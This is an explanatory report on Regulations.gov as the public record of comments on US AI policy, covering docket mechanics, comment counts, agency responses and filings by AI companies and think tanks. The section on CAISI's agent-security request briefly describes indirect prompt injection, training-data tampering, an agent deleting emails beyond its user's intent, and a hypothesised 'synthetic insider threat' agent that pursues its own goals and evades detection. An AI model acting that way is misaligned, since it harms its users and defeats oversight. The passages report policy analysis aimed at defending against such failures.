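# Regulations.gov as the public record of comments on US AI policy

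## What is Regulations.gov, and which comments on AI policy does it hold?

Regulations.gov is the website where most US federal agencies publish proposed regulations and collect written public comments on them. Anyone can file a comment or read those that an agency has posted. Agencies also use the site to ask the public questions before drafting any regulation, and many of its comments on AI answer such questions. Since 2023, AI companies, trade groups, think tanks, safety organisations and private individuals have used it to tell the government what it should do about AI.

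In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, the University of Washington researchers Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) found 40 federal notices that dealt closely with AI and led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The notices came from 10 agencies and received 13,698 comments in total, a modest number for federal regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported more than 4 million comments on a single 2014 proposal about greenhouse gases, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

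Everything on the site is in a docket, the online file for one agency action. A docket contains the agency's notice, any supporting documents and the public's comments. Each docket has an ID consisting of the agency's abbreviation, the year the agency opened the docket and a serial number. Searching for the ID is the surest way to find a comment round, which is one notice and all the comments people filed in response.

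### Who runs it

Before Regulations.gov existed, people who wanted to comment on a regulation had to know which agency was preparing it and when it would appear, then read it in a reading room, according to the eRulemaking Program Management Office, the federal office that runs the site. The E-Government Act of 2002 required agencies to put their dockets online and accept comments electronically. Six agencies, led by the EPA and the White House budget office (OMB), launched the site in January 2003, according to FedTech's *Regulations.gov* (2009).

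The EPA managed the programme until 2019, when OMB transferred it to the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services such as office space and purchasing to the rest of the government. In *Review of E-Rulemaking Comments Systems*, the GSA official Angerman (2019) told a Senate hearing that the transfer took effect on 1 October 2019. GSA still runs the site. According to *Modernizing regulatory services for the public and the federal government*, a page from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal computer upgrades, the system needs significant work, and service could be interrupted without it.

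GSA runs the system, and each agency is solely responsible for its own records. In its privacy assessment, GSA (2024) describes two linked parts: Regulations.gov, which the public sees, and the Federal Docket Management System (FDMS), where agency staff create dockets and process comments. Participation is voluntary, and Angerman counted 221 partner agencies in 2019, including agencies within larger departments. Each partner sets its own policy on what commenters must disclose and what it will post, which causes most of the inconsistencies in the record.

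### Proposed rules and requests for information

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how most federal agencies make binding rules. In the usual procedure, notice-and-comment rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. It then takes comments, considers them and issues a final rule. Agencies publish about 3,700 proposed rules a year, according to the GAO.

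An agency must consider every significant comment that arrives during the comment period. Courts have read the Act as also requiring a response, though the agency may agree, disagree or simply address the point, according to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026). Courts have also overturned rules because agencies did not explain them adequately. At the EPA, lawyers search the comments for signs that commenters may sue, and they review the draft responses closely. The agency then prints its responses in the introduction to the final rule and usually adds a separate response document to the docket, according to *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*, a guide from EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental agencies. Readers can therefore often follow an argument from a comment to the agency's answer.

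An agency does not have to respond to comments on a request for information (RFI), since it is asking questions and has proposed nothing binding. In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked which federal regulations hinder the development and use of AI. *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that OSTP will not reply to individual submissions and that no response will oblige it to pursue an idea.

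The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) took a similar approach in December 2025, when it asked how to speed up the use of AI in patient care. It said it would consider every comment that arrived on time but could not acknowledge or answer them individually. Instead, HHS responded with a public webinar in June 2026. According to the transcript of HHS's *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026), the HHS official Arman Sharma condensed the submissions into three needs: coordination across the department, help with putting AI tools into practice, and better ways of evaluating them. Sharma did not attribute any of these to a particular commenter, and someone who had filed a detailed proposal could not tell from his summary whether HHS had read, accepted or rejected it.

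### From notice to posted comment

For example, on 8 January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), about AI systems that can take actions on their own. The docket ID, NIST-2025-0035, contains the year 2025 because NIST opened the docket before the notice appeared. This difference often misleads people who search by date.

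Comments were due by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 9 March. NIST accepted them only through Regulations.gov, not by post, fax or email, but people who could not use the site could contact NIST for help. The agency asked respondents to state which of its questions they were answering and to attach copies of any research that was not widely available.

People comment through a short web form, which is described step by step in *Frequently Asked Questions* from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. The commenter types into a text box or attaches files of up to 10 megabytes each, then chooses to file as an individual, as an organisation or anonymously. Some agencies require further fields. After passing an automated test meant to keep out bots, the commenter submits the form and can ask for a tracking number by email. Organisations with a lot to say generally attach a PDF. Tran and colleagues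 found that the most substantive AI comments came as PDF attachments, so a reader who looks only at the text box will often see little more than "see attached".

The comment then goes to FDMS, where the public cannot see it. Agency staff can use the software to group near-identical letters, sort comments by subject and black out passages. FDMS keeps the unredacted original. When staff approve the comment, it appears on Regulations.gov. The Fish and Wildlife Service aims to post comments in one to two days, while OSHA typically takes up to five and may take longer when a campaign sends thousands of letters.

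NIST promised to post all relevant comments that met the deadline in its own docket "without change or redaction", so it warned commenters to leave out personal details and confidential business information. The policy protects the integrity of the posted text, but it also gives AI developers a strong reason to leave out sensitive evidence about security failures in their products.

### Whether anyone checks who the commenters are

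In general, nobody verifies commenters' identities. GAO found that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require commenters to identify themselves or agencies to verify the names they receive. NIST, OSTP and HHS can therefore all receive comments under any name. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *How We Handle Your Comments*, one of the fuller official explanations of the system, states that the service does not verify the submitter details displayed.

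When GSA introduced the bot test with a redesign of the site, it said the test would admit only "real people". Even if the test works perfectly, it shows only that a person filed the form, not which person, and that person can still paste in text written by a language model. GSA did check the identities of one kind of filer, groups that submitted comments in bulk for their supporters through a dedicated software connection. By August 2025 it had disabled that connection, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025). Supporters could still file directly on the site.

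The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its 2017 proposal about internet regulation, and journalists and others later reported that some of the names were probably false. The FCC runs its own comment system, but the law on identity is the same. The risk of forgery is small for comments in the name of a large AI company, since the company would soon notice and many companies publish their submissions themselves. Readers have much less information for checking who wrote comments in the names of private individuals and little-known organisations.

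The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Higgins of Louisiana, would require a stricter check. Agencies would have to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being had submitted each electronic comment. They would also have to label mass comments, meaning large numbers of identical or nearly identical comments from an organised campaign. The bill would not require proof of the commenter's name. It defines a comment as a submission under the rulemaking part of the Administrative Procedure Act, so on its face it would not cover answers to RFIs such as those from CAISI and HHS.

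### What the site lacks

Regulations.gov covers more agencies than any other single collection of federal comments on policy, but it is far from complete. GAO counted 128 agencies outside the system in March 2018. Most issued less than one proposed rule a year, but the FCC and the Securities and Exchange Commission are important exceptions. To assemble comments from 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, Spangher and colleagues had to collect from 15 other government systems as well as Regulations.gov. The FCC alone accounted for 30.6 million of the 42.3 million comments they collected.

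Regulations.gov is missing one of the main rounds of comments on AI policy. The White House took answers to its 2025 request on an AI Action Plan by email, and NITRD, the federal coordination office for computing research, posted them on its own website, so Tran and colleagues downloaded comments from there. They also had to file freedom-of-information requests for 146 comments, about 1% of their total, that agencies had not made public.

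Agencies can withhold comments from a docket that is otherwise public. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* list the usual grounds. The agency rejects threatening or profane comments without notice, and it restricts access to copyrighted material that the commenter has no right to distribute. It can also restrict comments that contain personal data or confidential business information. OSTP told respondents to its 2025 request only that it "may" post their submissions, a weaker commitment than NIST's.

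The copies on the site are temporary records under the retention schedule in GSA's privacy assessment. GSA may destroy them three years after the end of the fiscal year in which a posting becomes obsolete. The agency that asked for the comments holds the record copy. Anyone who relies on a particular comment would be wise to save it.

### Received and posted counts

The comment count is the most visible number on a docket, but it is easy to misread. The Federal Register's web page for the HHS request on AI in patient care showed 7,330 comments received in July 2026, a figure drawn from Regulations.gov. Congress.wiki's *Request for Information*, a third-party copy of the docket's data, showed 447. The smaller number is not officially confirmed, but a law firm's note on the request, JD Supra's *HHS Asks the Public*, reports a similar figure of "nearly 500 submissions" by the deadline.

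Both numbers can be right. The "Comments Received" total counts every signatory to a petition or form letter separately, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, so a petition with 5,000 signatures may appear on the site as one document and add 5,000 to the total. Staff can also add to the count by hand when a campaign mails its letters, and HHS allowed comments by mail. GAO found that some agencies posted every copy of a duplicate comment while others posted a single sample with a tally, and that practice varied even within one agency.

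The total also depends on what commenters enter. A person who attaches a file can state in a box how many people or organisations it represents, and the system adds that number to the count. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026) describes a test of this in July 2026 on an unrelated notice about public land. The docket showed 310 comments received. The day after one more comment was filed with 999,999 entered in the box, the total was more than a million, with 301 comments posted. The paper argues that the 500,000 comments newspapers had reported on an OMB rule about federal grants were mostly an effect of the same box, since OMB had posted only about 50,000 and the pattern of postings did not suggest a large backlog.

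How often this happens is disputed. A researcher who replied to the article had audited every attachment from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments, and found inflated numbers only from filers that were not legitimate organisations. The researcher's view was that established groups have a reputation with the agencies to protect. The gap in the HHS docket therefore most likely comes from a few filings with long lists of signatories, though a backlog of unposted comments or a false entry in the form would produce the same gap. A reader would have to open the attachments and count the signatories to find out.

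## Which AI comment rounds have mattered, and what did the agencies do with the answers?

Of the eleven comment rounds below, only two concerned rules that would bind AI developers or exporters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, ran both. It had not finalised one of the rules by September 2025, and the department stopped enforcing the other within four months of its publication. The other nine rounds contributed to reports, guidance and plans.

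| Agency | Docket ID | Notice | What the agency asked about | Comments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA | NTIA-2023-0005 | April 2023 | Ways to check that AI systems are safe, legal and effective | about 1,447 | Report, March 2024 |
| OMB | OMB-2023-0020 | November 2023 | Draft policy on agencies' own use of AI | — | Memorandum, March 2024; replaced April 2025 |
| NIST | — | December 2023 | Its tasks under the 2023 executive order on AI | — | Guidance on generative AI, July 2024 |
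| NTIA | NTIA-2023-0009 | February 2024 | Models whose weights (learned parameters) anyone can download | 332 | Report, July 2024: monitor, do not restrict for now |
| OMB | OMB-2024-0004 | March 2024 | How agencies should buy AI | — | Memorandum, autumn 2024; replaced April 2025 |
| BIS | BIS-2024-0047 | September 2024 | Proposed reporting by developers of advanced models | — | Not final by September 2025 |
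| BIS | — | January 2025 | Export controls on AI chips and model weights | — | Unenforced since May 2025, but still law in May 2026 |
| OSTP | none (email) | February 2025 | Priorities for an AI Action Plan | 10,068 posted | Plan, July 2025 |
| OSTP | OSTP-TECH-2025-0067 | September 2025 | Federal rules that hinder AI | — | — |
| HHS | — | December 2025 | AI in patient care | 447 or 7,330, depending on the count | Webinar, June 2026 |
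| CAISI (NIST) | NIST-2025-0035 | January 2026 | Security of AI agents | 932 (unconfirmed) | Summary report, 2026 |

The change of administration in January 2025 disrupted several of these efforts. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind NIST's request and the BIS reporting proposal, and OMB replaced both of its memoranda that April.

### NTIA on AI accountability

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. In April 2023 it asked how outsiders could get reliable evidence that an AI system is legal, effective, ethical and safe. In its notice in the Federal Register (2023), NTIA called providing such evidence "assurance". It had in mind audits, impact assessments, certification and testing.

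The government already had principles for AI in the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's later voluntary framework for managing risks. NTIA wanted a way to establish whether a given system lived up to them. It pointed to places that already required some checking, such as New York City, which has a law on automated hiring tools, and Colorado, which requires insurers to test their algorithms for bias. It also compared such checks to financial audits, which give investors a reason to trust a company's accounts.

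Comments were due on 12 June. Four days later NTIA (2023) announced that it had received roughly 1,447 and would use them in a report with policy recommendations. In the report, published in March 2024, NTIA recommended, among other things, that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems and that developers disclose standard information about their models. It cited individual comments in the footnotes, so readers can trace many passages to a particular filing. NTIA is an adviser and could not require audits itself, so its recommendations depended on other agencies or Congress to act.

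### The BIS reporting proposal

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect information from companies building the most powerful AI models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with a one-off mandatory survey of selected companies in January 2024. In September 2024 it proposed requiring developers to report regularly.

Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have to notify BIS if it trained a model using more than 10^26 computational operations, or planned to do so within six months. Anyone acquiring a computing cluster would also have to notify BIS if the cluster could theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations a second for AI training and its machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits a second. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded these thresholds, and that reporting would take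 them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

Each quarter, a company would email BIS, which would reply with questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them and seven more for any clarification. The questions would cover training plans, the ownership and protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or faulty behaviour. BIS could also ask about other safety and national security matters. A company with nothing left to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing.

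BIS gave the public a month to comment. It especially sought comments on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds and the secure storage of what companies sent in.

The main dispute was over legal authority. BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. The section lets the President collect information needed to carry out the Act, and earlier administrations had mostly used it for one-off surveys of industries relevant to defence. Critics argued that an emergency statute could not authorize permanent reporting by private AI companies in peacetime.

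Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, thought a court challenge would probably fail. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, and it does not limit surveys to a single occasion. Bullock also noted that a lawsuit would probably have to come from one of the companies covered, and the leading developers who commented had asked for changes to details without opposing mandatory reporting. He accepted that one could reasonably call the proposal bad policy, but expected BIS to adopt an amended version soon unless the next administration changed course.

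Revoking the 2023 executive order removed the instruction to BIS but left the Defense Production Act and the proposal in place. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows the reporting rule still listed under "Final Rule Stage" in September 2025. The listing is weak evidence that BIS meant to finish the rule, because the same part of the agenda included the repeal of the AI chip export rule, which BIS had still not carried out in May 2026. Without a final rule, the people who commented on the reporting proposal may never get a reply.

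BIS issued the chip export rule in January 2025 as an interim final rule, which an agency publishes before taking comments. Comments were due by 15 May, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it.

A year later GAO concluded that the announcement was itself a rule and that the department should have submitted it to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters that the original rule was still legally in effect and that they should keep checking transactions against it. BIS had hoped to propose a replacement by August 2025, but the administration withdrew a draft in March 2026. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the government (Freifeld, 2026).

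### The AI Action Plan

The Action Plan drew the most comments of any round in the table. President Trump ordered the plan in January 2025 to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. On 6 February, OSTP asked the public which actions the plan should include, with comments due by 15 March. The administration had already chosen the aim, so commenters were being asked how to achieve it.

NITRD posted 10,068 responses on its website after removing duplicates and submissions it considered non-responsive. The figure is therefore lower than the number of submissions received, and it isn't directly comparable with the totals on Regulations.gov. NITRD also tried to remove proprietary, copyrighted and sensitive personal material, so some of the posted texts may be incomplete.

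When the White House announced the release of the comments, OSTP director Michael Kratsios said their "huge volume" reflected Americans' deep interest in the future of AI. More than 9,000 came from individuals, and nearly all of those raised the risk that training AI models infringes copyright. The plan the White House published on 23 July does not mention copyright.

Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, made that comparison. They focused on 755 comments from companies, nonprofits, academics, professional associations and non-federal governments, and looked for their main requests in the 28-page plan.

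The White House plan included several of the organisations' requests. They had called for AI education and retraining, and the White House promised both. It also agreed with their requests for more data centres and a stronger electricity grid, but went further than most had suggested by proposing to speed up permits partly through cuts to environmental regulation. Many also wanted closer cooperation between government and industry, and support for NIST's voluntary risk framework. The White House kept the framework and gave NIST a good deal of new work, but called for removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

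Other parts of the plan had little to do with the comments. Only a few organisations had prioritised what the administration calls "woke AI", but it became a leading theme of the plan and the subject of an executive order. The White House also told agencies with discretionary AI funding to consider how strictly a state regulates AI before awarding money there. It asked for a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, had begun under President Biden, to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation".

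Besides copyright, the plan left out two common requests from organisations: a national privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. The missing privacy law is easier to explain, as the plan included no legislative priorities. The lack of safeguards is more revealing, because Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan found that even organisations that shared the administration's emphasis on faster development saw some need for safeguards.

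It is hard to tell whether the comments influenced the parts of the plan that agree with them, because an administration that wanted American dominance in AI would probably have supported data centres and training anyway. The treatment of copyright is clearer evidence, because thousands of people raised the issue and it still did not get into the plan.

The plan led directly to another comment round, OSTP's September 2025 request about regulations that hinder AI, with comments due by 27 October. OSTP asked six questions and wanted specific answers, including citations to the laws and regulations concerned. It was particularly interested in rules written on the assumption that a human is doing the work, such as safety standards for human drivers, or medical device rules that allow for only occasional updates. It also asked when a waiver or clearer guidance would be enough and when Congress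 would have to change the law. OSTP wrote that complete deregulation could not realise the benefits of AI, and that suitable policy was "critical to foster public trust".

### CAISI on the security of AI agents

In January 2026, CAISI asked a narrower and more technical question about how to secure AI agents. Because agents act on their own, their failures can do damage directly. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* describes several ways this can happen. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, which is known as indirect prompt injection. Someone may have tampered with the model's training data. The model may also cause harm without an attacker, for instance by meeting the literal terms of a task in a way its user never intended.

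CAISI asked about these threats, how to defend against them, how to measure security, and how to limit and monitor what an agent can access. It said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines and its own research.

The number of answers NIST received is uncertain. The reported total is 932, but NIST's published abstract of the results does not confirm it. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review for the think tank Technology Policy Institute, counts "over 80 substantive comments". The document numbers in its links go up to 532, so NIST probably received at least several hundred.

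If the figure of 932 is right, the review classed roughly one comment in eleven as substantive. It gives no criteria for that judgment, and it is presented as a selection of noteworthy filings. It links to about 70, nearly all from companies, trade associations, universities and other organisations. Such a selection could easily have missed a detailed comment from an independent engineer, so the count doesn't show that the other comments lacked substance.

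In 2026, NIST published its own summary of the comments, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement among commenters that AI agents bring new security threats, that security worries are slowing their adoption, and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

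Wallsten and Oh Lam independently reached a similar conclusion. The most common position in the filings they reviewed was that NIST should extend its existing security frameworks instead of building a new one. This agreement between two readings of the docket makes it more likely that the official summary represents the comments fairly, at least those from organisations.

Wallsten and Oh Lam also asked who would gain from the resulting standards, a question the commenters mostly ignored. Several companies proposed their own methods for identifying agents, and whichever design NIST favoured could become the one that competitors have to build around. This could happen even if the standard were voluntary, because courts may treat a NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care, and insurers and government buyers may require it. They did not claim that this would harm competition, but their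 argument explains why a company might put effort into answering a request that proposes no regulation.

### How agencies read comments

Contractors used to photocopy comments, cut out passages and sort the pieces by subject, the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese told a panel in July 2026 (Government Executive, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, 2026). Software can now do that sorting quickly and, in Coglianese's view, rather effectively.

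Agencies have several reasons to use AI. A single proposal can attract thousands of comments, and the Trump administration has cut the federal workforce while trying to repeal many regulations. The AI Action Plan also called on agencies to adopt AI faster to improve efficiency.

Some AI tools only sort comments, while others also interpret them or draft responses. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether a commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. The National Law Review describes a pilot in one EPA region that uses AI to summarise comments and draft responses, which the EPA does not classify as high impact.

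Labels such as "support" and "oppose" are of limited use in a rulemaking, because the agency has to answer a significant argument even if only one person makes it. A tool could correctly report 90% opposition and still miss the objection that later persuades a court.

At the July panel, Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the trade union federation, said courts might be troubled because judges check whether an agency drew a rational connection between the evidence and its decision, which is difficult if nobody can reconstruct how the software reached its result. Other speakers worried about deliberate misuse, including Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, who warned that officials could tell a model to ignore any comment that mentions race or gender. He noted that in 2025 government staff had used ChatGPT to decide whether humanities grants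 fell under diversity programmes that officials wanted to eliminate. Walter gave no example of an agency filtering comments this way, and the panel's sponsor was a left-leaning coalition that favours regulation. But outsiders would find such filtering hard to detect, which is part of the transparency problem that Jones and Ünel weigh against the gains in efficiency in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*

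Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, offers a more practical test in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). He says agencies should avoid using a language model where checking its work would take as much effort as doing the work themselves. A lawyer can quickly check a model's reading of one court case, but checking whether a summary of 5,000 comments has missed an important argument may require reading them all.

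Ascher suggests two ways around this. An agency could run the model on comments from an old rulemaking and compare the summary with the one its staff wrote at the time. With new comments, staff could pick a sample they consider significant and check whether the model identified them. Neither method would guarantee a complete summary, but each would help the agency estimate how often the tool fails. Ascher also recommends asking the model the same question more than once, since its answers can vary, and showing reviewers the prompts, in case the wording steered it towards a preferred conclusion.

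Agencies have a reason to take such precautions with proposed rules because they could lose in court. That threat is much weaker for RFIs, which make up most of the AI rounds and which agencies need not answer. If a model overlooked an important point in a response to an RFI, the commenter would probably never find out and would have little basis to sue.

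## What have AI companies, think tanks and safety groups told the agencies?

AI companies and their critics often described the same problems to the agencies and disagreed mainly about whether the government should force anyone to fix them. The divisions were different on copyright, where AI companies opposed publishers over training data, and on export controls, where AI companies opposed one another over chips.

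### Securing AI agents

Four filings in CAISI's docket show the range of views. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, filed one. Richard Mallah (2026) wrote *NIST RFI Response* for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works on large-scale risks from advanced AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, also filed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on NIST’s Request for Information* (2026) gives the free-market view.

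| Filing | Are existing standards enough? | Voluntary or mandatory? | What should government do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No, they overlook harm by an agent that nobody has attacked or misused | Opposes prescriptive technical mandates | Define terms, measure security, support industry-led standards |
| Mallah, for FLI | A useful base with three large gaps | Mandatory incident reports and lists of components | Clarify liability, set minimum standards for federal purchases |
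| CCIA | They already provide a baseline | Voluntary, consensus-based standards | Set the outcomes and leave the design to companies |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute | No view on NIST's standards; wants antitrust guidance updated | No explicit position | Protect security cooperation from antitrust action, promote regulatory sandboxes |

Anthropic argued that NIST's security guidance assumes harm comes either from an outside attacker or from a person deliberately misusing the system. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user tells an agent to delete the past month's emails and those from a particular person. The user means only emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes everything that meets either. Nobody attacked the agent, and it had permission to delete emails. NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers only things that happen "without lawful authority", so the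 deletion would arguably not count.

Mallah described a more alarming version of the same problem, which he called a "synthetic insider threat". An agent with legitimate access could pursue goals its owner doesn't share, gather data and passwords through steps that are each permitted, and learn to avoid detection. He also said that NIST's frameworks are designed only for software that behaves predictably, don't settle whether a user's or a developer's instructions take priority when they conflict, and don't cover what can emerge when many agents interact.

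The two filings disagree about the remedy. Anthropic wanted NIST to develop a shared vocabulary and reliable measurements, an approach it summed up as "facilitation over prescription". It argued that agent designs are changing too fast for the government to mandate any of them. It also thought market incentives were broadly sound, because large companies and regulated industries demand security before they use agents for sensitive work.

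Mallah thought companies had systematic reasons to hide their failures, so voluntary reporting would give the government incomplete information. He wanted incident reports to be mandatory above a set level of capability or scale of deployment. He also wanted a mandatory list of the models, tools and other components in each agent system. He asked officials to clarify that existing law makes developers and deployers liable for harm, a clarification that would not necessarily require new legislation.

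Anthropic's own evidence complicates its argument about the market. Anthropic reported that customers have no standard way to measure how secure an agent is, which makes it hard for them to reward security. Better measurement would help, but it would not give a company a reason to report an incident its customers never noticed. Mallah's case for mandatory reporting is stronger on this point.

CCIA was the most satisfied with existing law. It wanted new laws only where someone had demonstrated a gap, and said consumer protection law already covers unfair and deceptive practices involving AI agents. But it accepted that people should confirm consequential or irreversible actions, such as financial transfers, before an agent carries them out.

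The Competitive Enterprise Institute said that competitors who share information about attacks may fear an antitrust case, a problem the others largely did not address. The federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. A 2014 statement still permits companies to share technical information about cyber threats, but it describes those threats in terms such as malicious web addresses. The institute wanted the statement to include threats specific to AI, such as patterns of indirect prompt injection, and asked NIST to encourage a legal safe harbour for AI safety and security work. That would also make it easier for companies to share data on security incidents, as Anthropic proposed.

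Wallsten and Oh Lam list the institute among the groups that urged voluntary guidance. The institute may well favour this approach, but it did not explicitly ask for it in this docket. Anyone citing an organisation's position should check its filing, even when a careful summary exists.

The most common request in the review was that NIST extend its existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) were among those who asked for this, and they wanted NIST to add supplements on agents. Mallah also asked for extensions, so the agreement is narrower than it looks. An organisation can want NIST to build on its existing standards and also want the government to make parts of them compulsory.

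Commercial interests are easier to see in the debate over agents' identities. Okta, GoDaddy and Cloudflare were among the companies that wanted agents to carry credentials others could verify. Anthropic supported identification but warned that infrastructure companies between agents and websites could use it to block agents or charge them by default. It wanted each website's owner to decide. ACT, a trade group for app developers, raised the concerns of smaller companies and asked NIST not to assume that everyone has the resources of a giant cloud company.

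### Copyright and state AI laws

OpenAI and Google both wanted to keep training models on copyrighted material without the owners' permission. They relied on fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some unlicensed uses of protected works. In OpenAI's response to the AI Action Plan request, its head of global affairs, Christopher Lehane (2025), presented the issue as a matter of national security. He argued that Chinese developers would use the data whatever the law said, so restricting American companies would give China the lead, in which case "the race for AI is effectively over".

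Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) focused more on practical difficulties. The company said exceptions for AI training avoid long and unpredictable negotiations with data holders and do not significantly affect the owners of the works.

The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 media organisations, disputed that unlicensed training did little harm. It said the practice threatened news companies' revenue and proposed collaborative licensing, according to Just Security, a law and policy publication that compared the submissions. Lehane's national security argument has a weakness, because licensing would let American companies use the material if they paid for it. The argument therefore depends on the cost and delay being large enough to matter. Lehane estimated neither, although Google did address the delay.

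Both companies also asked for pre-emption, meaning that federal law would override state laws on the same subject. Lehane proposed that companies work voluntarily with the federal government on national security risks in return for protection from state rules on the security of advanced models. He cited 781 AI bills already introduced in the states that year, and acknowledged in a footnote that pre-emption would require an act of Congress. Google offered nothing comparable in return when it asked the administration to support overriding state laws on advanced models, arguing that regulating them was properly a federal matter.

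The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also worried about conflicting state laws, but it wanted the administration to prevent them by keeping the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. It argued that if the federal government provided no standards, states would write their own rules, adding to the state laws that companies dislike.

The Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, took no position on copyright or pre-emption in its filing. *Anthropic’s submission to the White House’s RFI on AI policy*, a summary posted on an online forum, lists neither subject among Anthropic's main recommendations. These omissions are weak evidence of what either organisation thinks, because OSTP let respondents choose their own priorities.

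### Export controls and model testing

AI companies disagreed about export controls. A January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorted countries into three tiers, with different limits on how many advanced chips each could buy. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one and abolish the caps on computing power. Google, which sells cloud services, said the rule could place "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers".

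Under the rule, a buyer in a middle-tier country could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic (2025) feared that smugglers would exploit this and asked the government to consider lowering the limit. The Institute for Progress (2025) calculated that a smuggler could obtain about 100,000 chips by setting up 60 shell companies, each ordering just under the limit. That is as many chips as the largest data centres then under construction would hold.

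The institute proposed a much lower limit for buyers in countries suspected of smuggling, unless the chips had features such as location tracking. This more selective approach would give chipmakers a reason to add those features and would cost them less than a general ban.

Anthropic and the institute both wanted to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H20 is worse than the H100 for a model's initial training, but the institute said it is about 20% faster at running one. Newer models do much more computing while they answer a question, and developers also use existing models to generate training data, so a chip that is good at running models can help to build them.

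According to Just Security, the Center for Data Innovation argued that American controls hurt American companies "without meaningfully slowing China's progress". The Institute for Progress quoted the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who said its problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. His remark is good evidence that the controls hindered one leading company, but not of how much they delayed Chinese AI overall, which is what the two think tanks disagreed about.

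Commenters agreed more on testing advanced models. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Institute for Progress all wanted a federal body with the expertise to do it. Lehane wanted participation to be "purely voluntary", with access to government contracts and classified threat intelligence as incentives. The Institute for Progress wanted the AI Safety Institute to concentrate on national security, and expected it to drift towards writing general guidelines if the White House didn't give it clear direction.

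Anthropic went further than OpenAI, saying that the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them. The government would first need the ability to gather such evidence. Anthropic reported that its latest model had become better at helping with some aspects of biological weapons development, and that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about making such weapons, even when the malicious purpose was obvious. These results supported the case for government testing, though they came from a competitor of DeepSeek.

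Google proposed that government and industry jointly develop standards for identifying national security risks. According to Just Security, Google opposed compulsory disclosures that might reveal trade secrets or help attackers. In a later policy paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google suggested that federal policymakers consider a dedicated regulatory organisation for frontier AI.

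The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said national security was too narrow a focus. It wanted NIST to assess whether AI systems work and treat people fairly, and asked for independent oversight of how national security agencies use them.

### An objection to the question

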